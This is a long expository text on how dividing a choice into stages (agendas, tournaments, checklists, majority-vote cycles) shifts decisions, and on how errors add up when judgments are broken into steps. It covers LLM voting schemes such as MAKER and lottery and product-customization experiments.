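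Suppose, though, that a traveler chooses the company first and considers only what each company has that the other lacks. Only the first offers free drinks, with a weight of .001, and only the second offers Hong Kong, with a weight of .05, so she picks the second 98% of the time. She then nearly always goes to Japan, which she much prefers, with a weight of .94. The second company's trip to Japan, which she would never have chosen directly, now has a 93% chance of being chosen. If that company stopped offering Hong Kong, which she hardly ever visits, that chance would fall back to zero.

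Hauser defends this apparent mistake for a traveler who has to choose a company in January and a destination in June, since she may give up free drinks to keep her options open. On that reading, the agenda changes her problem as well as her answer, because flexibility has no value to someone who chooses everything at once.

Counting features that groups share can also affect the choice. Suppose the weights are .4 for console and for color, and .1 for portable and for black and white. A buyer who first chooses between console and portable, ignoring color and black and white because both groups include them, takes the color console 64% of the time. If she counts those shared features fully when she compares the groups, consoles have a smaller relative advantage, and the figure drops to 48%.

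### Tournaments

The constant-ratio rule loses its immunity in a bottom-up agenda. Here are four options worth 4, 3, 2 and 1, with every match decided by the constant-ratio rule:

| First-round matches | Chance of the best option | Chance of the worst option |
|---|---|---|
| None (direct choice) | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 4 against 3, 2 against 1 | 0.41 | 0.07 |
| 4 against 2, 3 against 1 | 0.42 | 0.06 |
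| 4 against 1, 3 against 2 | 0.49 | 0.06 |

In the last row, the best option wins its opening match 4/5 of the time. In the final, it has a 3/5 chance of facing the option worth 3, which it beats 4/7 of the time, and a 2/5 chance of facing the option worth 2, which it beats 4/6 of the time. Its overall chance of winning is therefore 4/5 × (3/5 × 4/7 + 2/5 × 4/6), or 0.49. The draw affects this chance because it determines how often the best option meets its closest rival.

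Tournaments also affect elimination by aspects. Among the original four televisions, the easy comparison is between color and black and white, and the hard one is between console and portable. If each first-round match is between sets with the same cabinet, the sets differ only in color, and the black-and-white portable's chance of being chosen halves, from 0.0010 to 0.0005. If each match is between sets with the same kind of picture, a black-and-white set is certain to reach the final, and the black-and-white portable's chance rises to 0.063.

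Hauser proves that, in this kind of structure, making the easy comparisons first favors the options that were already more likely to win, and he recommends that order to anyone who wants the best product. His advice follows from a model of choice. Experiments are needed to test whether tournaments help real people, such as one in which participants chose among sixteen lotteries. Hauser found that tournaments can affect choices under every rule he studied, but all of those rules involve chance. A person who always picked the option highest in a fixed ranking would choose the same one in any tournament.

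### Fixed checklists

Some people eliminate options in a fixed order. A car buyer might ask for something under $30,000, then a manual transmission, then a sports car, then an Italian one. *A Million Answers to Twenty Questions* (Mandler, Manzini and Mariotti, 2008) calls such a list of yes/no properties a checklist. At each step the buyer keeps only the cars that have the property. If none of the remaining cars has it, she keeps them all and goes to the next property.

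Mandler and colleagues prove that anyone who uses a fixed checklist acts as if she were maximizing a consistent ranking, the economist's ideal that psychologists often contrast with shortcuts like this. Each option can be written as a row of yeses and noes in the order of the list. Of two options, the one with a yes at the first place where they differ ranks higher, much as a dictionary orders words by the first letter that differs. This ranking covers all pairs and never runs in a circle, and a person using the checklist always picks the highest-ranked option available.

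A short list can separate a surprising number of levels. Number eight options from 1 (worst) to 8 (best), and use three properties:

- belonging to {5, 6, 7, 8};
- belonging to {3, 4, 7, 8};
- belonging to {2, 4, 6, 8}.

Option 8 has all three properties, option 7 has only the first two, option 6 has only the first and third, and so on down to option 1, which has none. With yes written as 1 and no as 0, the answers are the binary numbers from 111 down to 000, so each additional property doubles the number of levels. Twenty properties can separate 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, levels.

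The theorem guarantees that such a list exists for any ranking with that many levels, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone could use it. It would be odd to ask whether an option is in {2, 4, 6, 8} unless that set matches a recognizable feature. Mandler and colleagues concede that the shortest list may not be the easiest to use. With everyday properties such as "cheap" and "Italian", a list of twenty properties may separate far fewer levels, because many combinations never occur.

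A fixed checklist protects a chooser from partition effects as long as she uses the same list at every stage and judges a group by its best member. This also helps explain Hauser's findings. Kohli and Jedidi (2015) show that elimination by aspects is equivalent to giving each aspect a random importance, drawn independently from an extreme value distribution. In effect, a chooser draws an order of aspects and uses it as a checklist. If she kept the same order for a whole tournament, the pairings could not change her choice. They can in Hauser's calculations because she draws a new order for every match.

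The order of the questions can change which option a person chooses. Suppose one apartment is cheap but far from work, and another is close but expensive. If her checklist starts with "cheap", she will choose the first apartment, and if it starts with "close", she will choose the second. Each checklist corresponds to a consistent ranking, but the two rankings are opposites. Checking her choices for consistency would therefore find nothing wrong under either order and would not help her decide which order to use.

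Some changes of order don't affect the choice. In a medical rule described by Mandler and colleagues, a doctor deciding whether to give a certain antibiotic to a child with pneumonia first withholds it if the child has had a fever for less than two days, then withholds it if the child is under three, and otherwise prescribes it. Swapping the questions about fever and age makes no difference, since both lead the doctor to withhold the drug. Moving "prescribe" to the top would give every child the drug. Order matters when the properties favor different options, but an option with every property on the list is chosen in any order.

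The list also has to stay the same across situations. Mandler and colleagues give the example of a shopper who looks first at the cameras on the top shelf. She may buy different cameras at two stores that have identical stock but shelve it differently, so no single ranking of cameras describes her choices.

### Criteria that compare options with one another

A checklist property is a fact about one option. Other criteria compare options, and whether such a criterion eliminates an option can depend on which rivals are present. Manzini and Mariotti (2007), in *Sequentially Rationalizable Choice*, study choosers who apply a fixed list of these criteria in a fixed order. Starting from a set S, they define

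- M₀(S) = S;
- Mᵢ(S) = the options in Mᵢ₋₁(S) that no other option in Mᵢ₋₁(S) beats on criterion i.

A pattern of choices is sequentially rationalizable if some such list always leaves exactly the option that the person chose.

Their example is an arbitrator who has to pick one of three ways to divide money. She first rejects any division that is worse for somebody and better for nobody than another available one. She then takes the fairest of those left. With some amounts filled in, and fairness measured by the gap between the two people's shares, the choices might be:

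| Division | Ann gets | Bob gets | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | $5 | $5 | $0 |
| b | $4 | $7 | $3 |
| c | $10 | $6 | $4 |

When all three divisions are available, the arbitrator eliminates a because both people get more under c, then chooses b over c because b is fairer. Offered only a and b, she chooses a, because neither division is better for both people and a is fairer. Offered only b and c, she chooses b, and offered only a and c, she chooses c. Her pairwise choices form a cycle, since a beats b, b beats c and c beats a.

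Whoever presents the options two at a time can therefore get any result by choosing the order. If the arbitrator compares a and b first, a wins and then loses to c. If she compares b and c first, b wins and then loses to a. If she compares a and c first, c wins and then loses to b. The division introduced last always wins, although she uses the same criteria in the same order each time. Reversing the order of her criteria also changes the result. If she puts fairness first, she picks a from the full set.

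Bar-Hillel and Margalit (1988) count this exposure to manipulation among the penalties for preferences that run in a circle. Another is that a trader could charge the arbitrator a little for each swap around the circle, leaving her with the division she started with and less money. The arbitrator might reply that her procedure is reasonable, and Manzini and Mariotti agree that it seems so. Her pairwise choices differ from her choice from the full set because a division can survive in a pair when the one that would rule it out is missing.

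Circles also arise when a chooser ignores small differences. A house buyer may put price first but not let a few dollars outweigh a much better neighborhood. In *Choice by lexicographic semiorders* (2009), Manzini and Mariotti model this with criteria that rate each option good, neutral or bad and eliminate bad options only when a good one is present. In one of their examples, with three options and three criteria, any option can win from the full set, depending on the order of the criteria.

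Sequential elimination can't produce every kind of inconsistency. If an option wins every pairwise comparison, a sequential chooser must also pick it from the full set. For each rival, the earliest criterion that separates the two favors the winner, so no rival can eliminate it. Manzini and Mariotti use this to prove that a sequential chooser departs from a single consistent ranking only if her pairwise choices form a cycle. Her choices between pairs are therefore enough to determine whether dividing up the options could change her choice.

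### Plott's condition

The general requirement that the division should not matter comes from Plott (1973), in *Path Independence, Rationality, and Social Choice*. Write c(S) for the option that a person chooses from the set S. Her choices are path independent if, for all sets A and B,

c(A ∪ B) = c({c(A), c(B)})

A chooser passes the test if she can split the options in any way, choose from each part, then choose from the winners, and always end up with what she would have chosen from all the options together. The arbitrator fails because she picks b when she sees all three divisions, but ends up with c when they are split into {a, b} and {c}.

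If a person always picks exactly one option, path independence is as strict a requirement as having a consistent ranking. Suppose she chooses x from a large set, and S is any part of that set that contains x. If she instead chooses one option from S and one from the rest, then chooses between those two, path independence requires that she still end up with x. She must therefore choose x from S. So removing options she did not choose never changes her choice. On a finite set of options, that property is equivalent to maximizing a single ranking.

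The condition is weaker if a stage can have several winners. For example, two reviewers might shortlist each one's favorite application. If one ranks three applications a, b, c and the other ranks them c, b, a, they shortlist a and c. If they start with only a and b, both go through, and adding c then removes b, which gives the same shortlist. Any other split also works, because a reviewer's overall favorite is always her favorite in whichever part contains it. But no single ranking produces these shortlists. A ranking that kept both options from {a, b} and both from {b, c} would have to treat all three as equal, and would then keep b in the full set. So a panel that can postpone its final choice can avoid path dependence even when its members disagree.

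### Majority votes and the Condorcet cycle

A group that has to pick one winner by majority vote has no such protection, even if each member has a consistent ranking. The classic case is named after the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician and philosopher:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | A | B | C |
| Voter 2 | B | C | A |
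| Voter 3 | C | A | B |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. The majority preferences form a cycle, like the arbitrator's choices, so no ranking can satisfy all three majorities, just as no budget could satisfy all the majorities in List's government.

Many legislatures put two options to a vote and then set the winner against the next. Barberà and Gerber (2017), who study how voters and agenda setters behave under such procedures, note that people have known since ancient times that the order of consideration matters. With these three voters, whoever sets the order can choose the winner:

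| First vote | Winner then faces | Result if everyone votes for the option they prefer | Result if everyone looks ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | C | C | B |
| B against C | A | A | C |
| A against C | B | B | A |

The last column shows the winner when voters look ahead. In the agenda that begins with A against B, everyone can see that A would lose to C in the final and that B would beat C, so the opening vote is in effect a choice between C and B, which B wins. Voter 1 likes A best but votes for B, because a vote for A would help to elect C, her last choice. Foresight changes the winner under every agenda, but the agenda setter can still get any of the three options by choosing a different order.

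The same circle can arise in one person's choices. Mandler's *Coarse, efficient decision-making* (2018) treats a person's criteria as voters. Someone choosing a movie might rank the candidates by genre, by director and by cast, and between any two pick the one that ranks higher on most criteria. If her rankings follow the same pattern as those of Condorcet's three voters, her choices run in a circle.

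The comparisons can't run in a circle if every criterion sorts the movies into just two categories, such as famous cast or not. One movie then beats another on more criteria than it loses exactly when it is in the top category more often, so the comparisons follow a ranking by how often each movie is in the top category. Since this count includes all the criteria, their order doesn't matter, and neither does the order in which she compares the movies. The same holds if some criteria count more than others.

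Mandler also argues that coarse criteria take little effort to use. Suppose the genre criterion has four categories, the director criterion three and the cast criterion two. Together they can distinguish 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 kinds of movie. Ordering the categories within each criterion takes only 10 pairwise comparisons in total, while comparing 24 movies directly takes 276. Five two-category criteria could distinguish 32 kinds with 5 comparisons. Two-category criteria lose this advantage if finding and weighting a new criterion takes much more effort than adding a category to an old one.

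Coarse criteria remove the circle by discarding information, but someone still has to choose the cutoff between categories. If Condorcet's voters each approve only their first choice, the three options tie with one vote each. If voter 2 also approves her second choice, C wins. If voter 1 approves her second choice instead, B wins. Moving one voter's cutoff decides the outcome even though no voter's ranking has changed, which is itself a partition effect.

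## How errors in the parts add up in the whole

Breaking a judgment into a sequence of questions can change the answer even if the judge handles every step correctly. Real judges also get some sub-questions wrong. If the combination rule always turns right sub-answers into the right final answer, whether splitting the judgment improves it depends on how large the errors in the parts are and whether they tend to occur together.

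### Rounding to yes or no

Suppose a project will succeed only if three independent conditions hold, and a grant reviewer thinks each is 80% likely. She answers yes to all three questions, so the project passes a rule that requires every answer to be yes. But the chance that all three conditions hold is only 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. A fourth such condition lowers it to 41%, so the project will probably fail even though she answers yes to every question.

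When one yes is enough, rounding errs in the other direction. If a project needs only one of three independent approaches to work, and each has a 40% chance, the reviewer answers no three times, even though the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.6³ ≈ 78%.

As with List's two 70% premises, carrying the probabilities forward avoids both mistakes. But multiplying them is correct only if the conditions are independent. If the three 80% conditions always hold or fail together, the chance that all of them hold is 80%, and if no two ever fail together, it is 40%. Each later question therefore has to be about how likely a condition is given that the earlier ones hold. A judge who sees only one step can't answer that unless she is told what to assume. People can also go wrong when they judge the whole directly. In *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions*, Fischhoff (1985) asked people for the chance that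 three independent events would all happen, and they greatly overestimated it.

Rounding also loses information when votes pass through a hierarchy. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models nine workers in three teams, whose leaders pass on either the team's majority verdict or its number of yes votes. Suppose four of the nine workers vote yes, so a full count gives a no. If leaders pass on majority verdicts, the final answer is yes when the yes votes are split two, two and zero across the teams, but no when they are split two, one and one. This is a partition effect, because only the grouping differs. If each worker independently errs 20% of the time, the final verdict is wrong 2.0% of the time when leaders pass on counts and 3.0% when they pass on majority verdicts.

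### Chains of steps

If a task has n steps and each is right with independent probability p, all of them are right with probability pⁿ. At 99% accuracy per step, that probability is 90% for ten steps and 37% for 100. Someone who judged the whole question directly and was right half the time would do better than the 100-step version, which would need 99.3% accuracy per step to match that. This comparison assumes that a single wrong step ruins the result and that no later step repairs it.

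When an argument is checked step by step, adding steps makes a sound argument more likely to be wrongly rejected, but it doesn't make any particular flaw easier to miss. Suppose an argument passes only if 100 judges each approve one step, and each judge independently has a 1% chance of rejecting a sound step. A completely sound argument then fails 63% of the time. But if one step is flawed, the chance that its judge misses the flaw doesn't depend on the number of other steps.

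Taking a majority vote at each step can make a long chain much more reliable. If three independent voters answer each question, the error per step falls from 1% to 0.03%, and the chance of getting 100 steps right rises from 37% to 97%. If the three instead each completed the whole chain alone, at least two would be right only 30% of the time, which is worse than trusting one of them. Majority voting reduces accuracy when each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, as is the case here for the whole chain but not for a single step.

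### A million steps without an error

The strongest test of step-by-step voting is in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025). Their system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. MAKER solved it with 20 disks, which takes at least 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, language models working alone usually succeeded with up to five or six disks but failed almost every time with more.

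MAKER makes a separate call to a language model for each move. The model receives the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returns the next move and the new position. The system keeps asking until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the winning answer is right with probability

pᵏ ÷ (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

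If each vote is 99% accurate, requiring the winning answer to lead by two votes at each step gives a 99% chance of completing 100 steps without an error. Requiring a lead of four gives the same chance for a million steps. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long tasks need few extra votes per step.

In the actual run, a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, made every move correctly with a required lead of three. The task had to be divided into small steps because a model with 99% accuracy per move would get 1,000 consecutive moves right only about once in 23,000 attempts, and the system would take a very long time to produce matching answers.

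The task was also unusually suited to this treatment. The prompt supplied the strategy, so every step had one right answer, which depended only on the current position and was short enough for the system to check whether two answers matched exactly. Meyerson and colleagues call this execution. They distinguish it from insight, which includes finding a strategy, and they expect some insight steps to carry uncertainty that can't be removed. Judging whether a research method is rigorous is very different from moving a disk by a known rule.

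### When voters make the same mistakes

Suppose every voter answers 99% of questions correctly, but the other 1% are misleading and everyone gets them wrong. Each voter is as accurate as before, but adding votes no longer makes any step more accurate, and the chance of getting 100 steps right is back to 37%.

*Odds Law* (2026) proves that, as the number of voters grows, the chance of a wrong majority approaches the share of cases in which a shared cause makes each voter more likely to be wrong than right. If no shared cause is that strong, the majority still converges on the truth, but more slowly.

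The slowdown can be severe. For N voters who are each right with probability p, *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of correct votes as

p(1 − p) ÷ N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between two voters' correctness. With no correlation, the variance shrinks toward zero as voters join. With a correlation of 0.1, it never falls below a tenth of its value for one voter. By this measure, a thousand such voters are worth about ten independent ones.

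Language models share mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Weaker models outvoting stronger ones could explain part of that gap. But the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, which suggests shared misconceptions.

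An organizer can partly adjust for shared errors. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) fits a model of these errors to votes from 28 language models on four tasks. It then uses the model to choose how many approvals to require when wrongly accepting a case is more or less harmful than wrongly rejecting one. A stricter threshold still can't reject a bad case that every voter approves.

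Errors in MAKER's votes were mostly independent. In two runs on the same 10,000 random steps, GPT-4.1-mini never got the same step wrong twice, though the full run had a few much harder steps, one of which took 18 rounds of voting. MAKER discards answers that are very long or in the wrong format, because both tend to occur when the reasoning is confused. When the researchers repaired badly formatted answers instead, more steps started with two wrong votes than would be expected if errors were independent. Discarding answers this way doesn't catch mistakes that are short and correctly formatted.

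### Multiplying and averaging estimates

When a sub-answer is a number, the size of the errors matters as well as how often they occur. *Judgmental Decomposition* (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994) gives the example of estimating the yearly circulation of a proposed magazine about raising exotic animals. Most people would say they have no idea, but they could estimate how many people keep such animals, what share of them would buy the magazine, and how many copies each buyer would take in a year, then multiply the three numbers.

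Suppose an estimate is the product of three numbers, each uncertain by a factor of 2, so a typical error doubles or halves the number. If all three errors went the same way, the product would be off by a factor of 8, but independent errors partly cancel. Multiplying numbers means adding their logarithms, and the typical size of a sum of independent errors is the square root of the sum of their squares. Each number contributes ln 2 = 0.69, so the total is √3 × 0.69 = 1.20, and e^1.20 is about 3.3. The split estimate is therefore more precise than a direct guess that is uncertain by a factor of 10, but slightly less precise than one that is uncertain by a factor of 3.

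More generally, for n factors with the same typical logarithmic error s and correlation ρ between errors, splitting reduces random error if

s × √(n(1 + (n − 1)ρ)) < the typical logarithmic error of the direct estimate

If each component is uncertain by a factor of 2 and a direct guess by a factor of 10, splitting a quantity into components that are multiplied together helps with up to eleven components when their errors are independent, but with no more than three when the errors are perfectly correlated. MacGregor and Armstrong likewise say that the whole should be hard to estimate, the parts should have smaller relative errors, and those errors should not have strong positive correlations. They give the example of two components that are each 20% too high, which make the product 44% too high. In their experiments, splitting helped mainly with very large, uncertain quantities and often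 reduced accuracy otherwise.

Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer (1988), in *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*, applied this kind of analysis to probabilities. They used a measurement model from psychology to express the random error of a split estimate in terms of its components, and compared that error with the error of a direct estimate.

Splitting a probability estimate into parts can make it more or less accurate than a direct estimate. Suppose a reviewer wants the probability that a drug trial will succeed, which depends partly on whether it recruits enough patients. She estimates the chance of recruiting enough, then the chance of success with and without them, and takes the weighted average. Assume recruitment has a 50% chance, and each of her estimates, including a direct one, has an independent typical error of 10 percentage points. If success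 is 60% likely with enough patients and 40% likely without, the split estimate has an error of about 7.5 points, which is better than the direct estimate. If the figures are 90% and 10%, its error is about 10.8 points, which is slightly worse, because most of any error in the recruitment estimate carries into the final answer.

Weighted scores are less sensitive to errors in the parts. If the criteria are equally weighted and have independent errors of the same size, averaging four of them halves the error of a single rating, but halving it again takes sixteen. *Random Error in Additive Decompositions of Multi-attribute Utility* (Ravinder and Kleinmuntz, 1991) works out when such sums are more consistent than direct ratings. *Effects of Decomposition Level on the Intrarater Reliability of Multiattribute Alternative Evaluation* (Cho, 1992) finds that adding criteria usually reduces the variance,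 with diminishing returns. Lower variance makes the scores more repeatable, but it doesn't correct for a criterion missing from the list.

### The best number of steps

Even when splitting a question into parts improves the answer, splitting it further may not. Mosleh and Bier (1992), in *On Decomposition and Aggregation Error in Estimation*, discuss what determines the best level of detail for numerical estimates, and show by example that using too much or too little detail can cause significant inaccuracy. Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, derive the best number of steps for language models that write out their reasoning before answering.

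This analysis treats a question as a choice among N possible answers, which a model learns to make from training examples. More possible answers make this harder in two ways. Each answer has fewer examples, and the answers lie closer together, so the model has to draw finer distinctions. Each effect multiplies the error by about N^(1/d), so together they multiply it by about N^(2/d), where d is the number of independent dimensions along which the inputs vary.

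The model can instead reach its answer through a series of smaller choices. Two choices among eight options can single out one of 64 answers, for example. The errors of the steps then roughly add, so the total is proportional to the sum of m^(2/d) over the steps, where m is the number of options at each. For 64 possible answers, the relative errors are:

| Steps | Error if d = 2 | Error if d = 6 |
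|---|---|---|
| One choice among 64 | 64 | 4.0 |
| Two choices among 8 | 16 | 4.0 |
| Three choices among 4 | 12 | 4.8 |
| Six choices between 2 | 12 | 7.6 |

The numbers are comparable only within a column. With two dimensions, splitting the judgment cuts the error by as much as four-fifths. With six, splitting it into choices among eight options does not reduce the error, and splitting it into yes/no questions nearly doubles it. Uneven steps produce larger errors than even ones. For example, with two dimensions, a choice between 2 options followed by a choice among 32 gives an error of 34, compared with 16 for two choices among 8.

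The error is smallest when each step has e^(d/2) options, where d is the number of dimensions. That is about 3 options for two dimensions and 20 for six. Splitting a choice among N final options into more steps reduces the error until there are (2/d) × ln N steps, when each step has that many options, and increases it after that. A more capable model should need fewer steps because it captures more of the relevant dimensions.

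Nadgir and colleagues trained small models on artificial problems and found, as predicted, that extra steps hurt when each step had few options and helped when each had many. The evidence from full-sized language models is weaker. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and DeepSeek-V3 generally made the fewest errors on mathematics problems at intermediate lengths of reasoning, but the hardest group of competition problems showed no clear best length. The researchers acknowledge that these results don't definitively prove that a best length exists.

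The derivation compares upper limits on the error and assumes that the model can already recognize which next steps are plausible. The categories must also be natural. In an image-recognition test, error grew with the number of categories when the researchers grouped images by meaning, but stayed roughly constant when they grouped them at random.

MAKER succeeded by cutting its task as finely as possible and correcting errors by voting after each step. This is compatible with the idea of a best depth, because the model of Nadgir and colleagues instead lets every step's error add to the total. Extra steps reduce accuracy only slightly if independent votes can correct almost all the mistakes in each one.

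## Experiments on people choosing among options in stages

The models of elimination show how stages would affect someone who followed a given rule exactly. Experiments can show whether stages change what real people choose, but it is harder to learn whether they improve the choice. If a buyer picks one television in a tournament and another from the full display, nobody else knows which one suits her better. *Reducing Choice Overload without Reducing Choices* (Besedeš, Deck and colleagues, 2014) avoided this problem by using lotteries that had the same prize and differed only in the chance of winning it. Anyone who wants the money should pick the lottery with the highest chance, whatever their attitude to risk.

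### Sixteen lotteries, one of them best

The 111 participants came from an online panel and averaged 48 years old. Each lottery was a list of six or eight card numbers between 1 and 12. The screen showed how many cards of each number were in a deck of 100, and a lottery paid $25 if the participant drew a card whose number was on its list. To find a lottery's chance of winning, a participant had to add up the card counts for its numbers. The best of the sixteen lotteries won about 80% of the time and the worst about 34%.

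Every participant used three procedures, in random order:

- **All at once:** choose one lottery from all sixteen.
- **Keep one:** choose one of four, then compare it with three new ones, and continue for five rounds.
- **Tournament:** choose a winner from each of four heats of four, then choose among the four winners.

Keep-one and the tournament each involve five choices among four lotteries and differ only in when an earlier winner reappears. Someone who always chose the lottery with the highest chance would get the same result from all three procedures, as Plott's condition requires.

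| Procedure | Chose the best lottery | Average loss in chance of winning | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 23% | 14 points | 89 seconds |
| Keep one | 25% | 14 points | 124 seconds |
| Tournament | 36% | 12 points | 142 seconds |

People chose the best option significantly more often with the tournament than with either of the other procedures, which did not differ significantly from each other. The benefit in money was small, at two percentage points of a $25 prize, or 50 cents.

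### Why keeping the favorite didn't help

Both staged procedures made each choice easier. People picked the best of the four lotteries on screen 46% of the time in keep-one and 48% in the tournament, compared with 23% when they saw all sixteen. (Guessing would give 25% with four lotteries and 6% with sixteen, so part of that difference is automatic.)

The staged procedures also create more opportunities for error. In the tournament, the best lottery has to win its heat and the final. If errors were independent, it would win both 23% of the time (0.48²). In keep-one, it has to win the round it appears in and every later round, which would happen about 16% of the time on the same assumption. The actual rates were higher, at 36% for the tournament and 25% for keep-one, so the errors were not independent.

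Differences in skill could explain some of this. Suppose a third of people always find the best lottery and everyone else guesses. The average success rate per round would then be 50%, and 37.5% of people would end the tournament with the best lottery, close to the actual results. But keep-one would also give 37.5%, so differences in skill alone don't explain why keep-one did worse.

Besedeš and colleagues attribute the gap to status quo bias, a tendency to stay with an earlier choice. They estimated that winning the previous round helped a lottery as much as adding about 10 percentage points to its chance of paying out, so participants were about as likely to choose a previous winner with a 70% chance as a new lottery with an 80% chance. The best lottery was only five to eight points better than the second best, so a participant who already held the second best would often keep it when the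 best one appeared. The tournament avoids this bias because every lottery in a heat is new and every lottery in the final is a previous winner.

A participant may keep a lottery in the next round out of attachment to the earlier choice, or because they make the same mistake in adding up its odds. *Past Decisions Do Affect Future Choices* notes that psychologists have discussed several mechanisms that could make an earlier choice more attractive. Even when people see all the options together, they can create stages for themselves by finding the best of a few that caught their attention before considering the rest.

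In a recent theoretical paper, *Pairwise Beats All-at-Once*, Das (2026) argues that online shops should use the kind of procedure that failed in this experiment, showing products two at a time and carrying the winner forward. In Das's example, a customer values coffee at 8, juice at 7 and tea at 6. If she sees all three at once, she may overlook the coffee and take the juice, but if she compares coffee with tea and then the winner with juice, she chooses the coffee. The argument assumes that she gives each pair her full attention and doesn't favor the winner of the previous pair. Das offers a model but no customer data, so the lottery results remain a reason to doubt the recommendation.

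Even without status quo bias, carrying a winner through a long series of comparisons is risky. Suppose a person compares sixteen options in pairs, and the best option independently wins each of its comparisons 95% of the time. If the options come in random order and each winner faces the next option, the best option has a 67% chance of being the final choice. In a four-round knockout, which also takes fifteen comparisons, it has an 81% chance.

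### People disliked the procedure that worked best

After trying all three procedures, participants ranked them. The computer then eliminated one at random, and each participant did a fourth task with whichever of the other two they had ranked higher, which gave them a reason to rank honestly.

Of the 111 participants, 59 liked choosing all at once best and 23 liked the tournament best, while 56 ranked the tournament last. Thirty participants had done better in the tournament than under either of the other procedures, but 73% of them still preferred to choose all at once. The tournament's extra time doesn't seem to explain this preference, which was about as common among those for whom the tournament had added relatively little time.

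Besedeš and colleagues suggest that people may be poor judges of how well they decided. Participants learned after each task whether they had won, but a lottery with a 60% chance of winning usually pays out, so they could infer little from a win about whether a better lottery was available.

In the fourth task, 40% of the people who used the tournament found the best lottery, compared with 15% of those who chose all at once. This comparison is weaker than the first one because the groups were partly self-selected and only 25 people used the tournament. Still, the result suggests that letting people pick their own procedure would not have solved the problem.

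### A second test, with students

Four years later, the same four researchers and Mark Schneider found almost no advantage for the tournament (Schneider, Deck and colleagues, 2018, *Optimizing Choice Architectures*). In their experiment, 120 students at a California university chose from similar sets of sixteen lotteries, with a $20 prize. The students found the best lottery 75.8% of the time in a tournament and 74.2% when they chose among all sixteen at once, a difference that was not significant.

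These students did far better than the online panel under both procedures. Education may partly explain this, since in the first experiment participants with some college education were about 20 percentage points more likely to choose the best lottery than those without.

The students also took a seven-question cognitive reflection test, which measures whether people stop to check an intuitive answer that happens to be wrong. The results differed by score:

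| Test score | Students | Best choice, all at once | Best choice, tournament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 42 | 61.9% | 54.8% |
| Medium | 38 | 73.7% | 84.2% |
| High | 40 | 87.5% | 90.0% |

Schneider and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model of errors. They estimate that low scorers make a mistake 38% of the time with sixteen lotteries and 26% of the time with four. The tournament requires two correct choices, so low scorers would succeed 55% of the time (0.74²), compared with 62% when choosing from all sixteen at once. Medium scorers err 26% of the time with sixteen lotteries but only 8% with four, so the split would raise their success rate from 74% to 85%. The same tradeoff between easier steps and more chances to err determines whether a long chain of reasoning steps beats a direct answer.

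The model fits the data perfectly only because it uses six error rates to describe six results. A better check is to count errors in the heats that contained the best lottery. The three groups erred in 26%, 7% and 5% of those heats, close to the model's estimates of 26%, 8% and 5%. The larger uncertainty is whether the low scorers' reversal is real, because their seven-point difference was not significant. The medium scorers' gain in best choices was not significant either, although their average choice ranked significantly higher in the tournament.

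The students used four other procedures. They either rated each lottery on a seven-point scale of faces, from neutral to happy, or stated the most they would pay for it. They did this once with all sixteen lotteries on the screen and once with the lotteries appearing one at a time. The lottery with the highest rating or price counted as their choice.

Students gave the best lottery the top rating more often when they saw all sixteen lotteries together (71.8%) than when they saw them one at a time (58.5%). For prices, the figures were 67.7% and 52.3%. Students who saw one at a time had to remember their earlier judgments to judge later lotteries consistently, even though each lottery's chance of winning can in principle be worked out without looking at the others. High scorers had the largest drop, from 86.9% to 62.7% for ratings, and were the only group in which the difference was significant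 on its own.

Direct choice also produced the best choice slightly more often than rating did, and rating slightly more often than pricing, but these differences were not significant. A follow-up study that used ratings and prices within tournaments found the same ranking.

### The order of questions when people design a suit or a car

A customer ordering a custom-made suit answers a series of questions about fabric, lining, buttons and so on. Her answer to one doesn't logically settle the others, as it can for List's judge. *Order in Product Customization Decisions* (Levav, Heitmann and colleagues, 2010) found that order still mattered. In one field experiment with suits and two with cars, the order of the questions changed the design of the suits people configured and the design and price of the cars they bought. This happened because the order changed how often customers accepted the default,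 the option the company had suggested.

An earlier conference abstract, *Order in Product Customization Decisions* (2008), describes the comparison. Some customers went through the features from those with the most options to those with the fewest, and others went in the opposite order. Customers could go back and change any earlier answer.

The abstract's explanation is that evaluating options is tiring and that people put too much effort into the decision in front of them, as if it were nearly the last. Someone who starts by comparing dozens of fabrics has less energy left for the buttons and accepts the default, even though there are only a few kinds to compare. Someone who starts with the buttons is still fairly fresh when she reaches the fabrics. A company could exploit this by putting long lists first and making the defaults for later questions expensive.

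The effect of order could also have a cause other than fatigue. A press release from the University of Chicago Press describes later work by Levav, Nicholas Reinholtz and Claire Lin on people shopping for several products in one trip. The researchers attribute the effect to a mindset that carries over between products. Shoppers who start with a small set look for the best option and keep doing so, while those who start with a large set settle for one that is good enough. A break between questions should weaken the effect if fatigue is the cause, but might not if the cause is a mindset.

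These experiments provide stronger evidence than the lotteries that order matters in real purchases, but they can't show which order served customers better. A default may be a sensible choice for most people, and a customer who pays more may get a car she likes more. In the lottery experiments, the right answer is the same for everyone, so researchers can identify mistakes and estimate how often people make them at each stage. But the lottery task consists mostly of adding up odds, while choosing a car also involves finding out what one wants.

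### Two sodas or one

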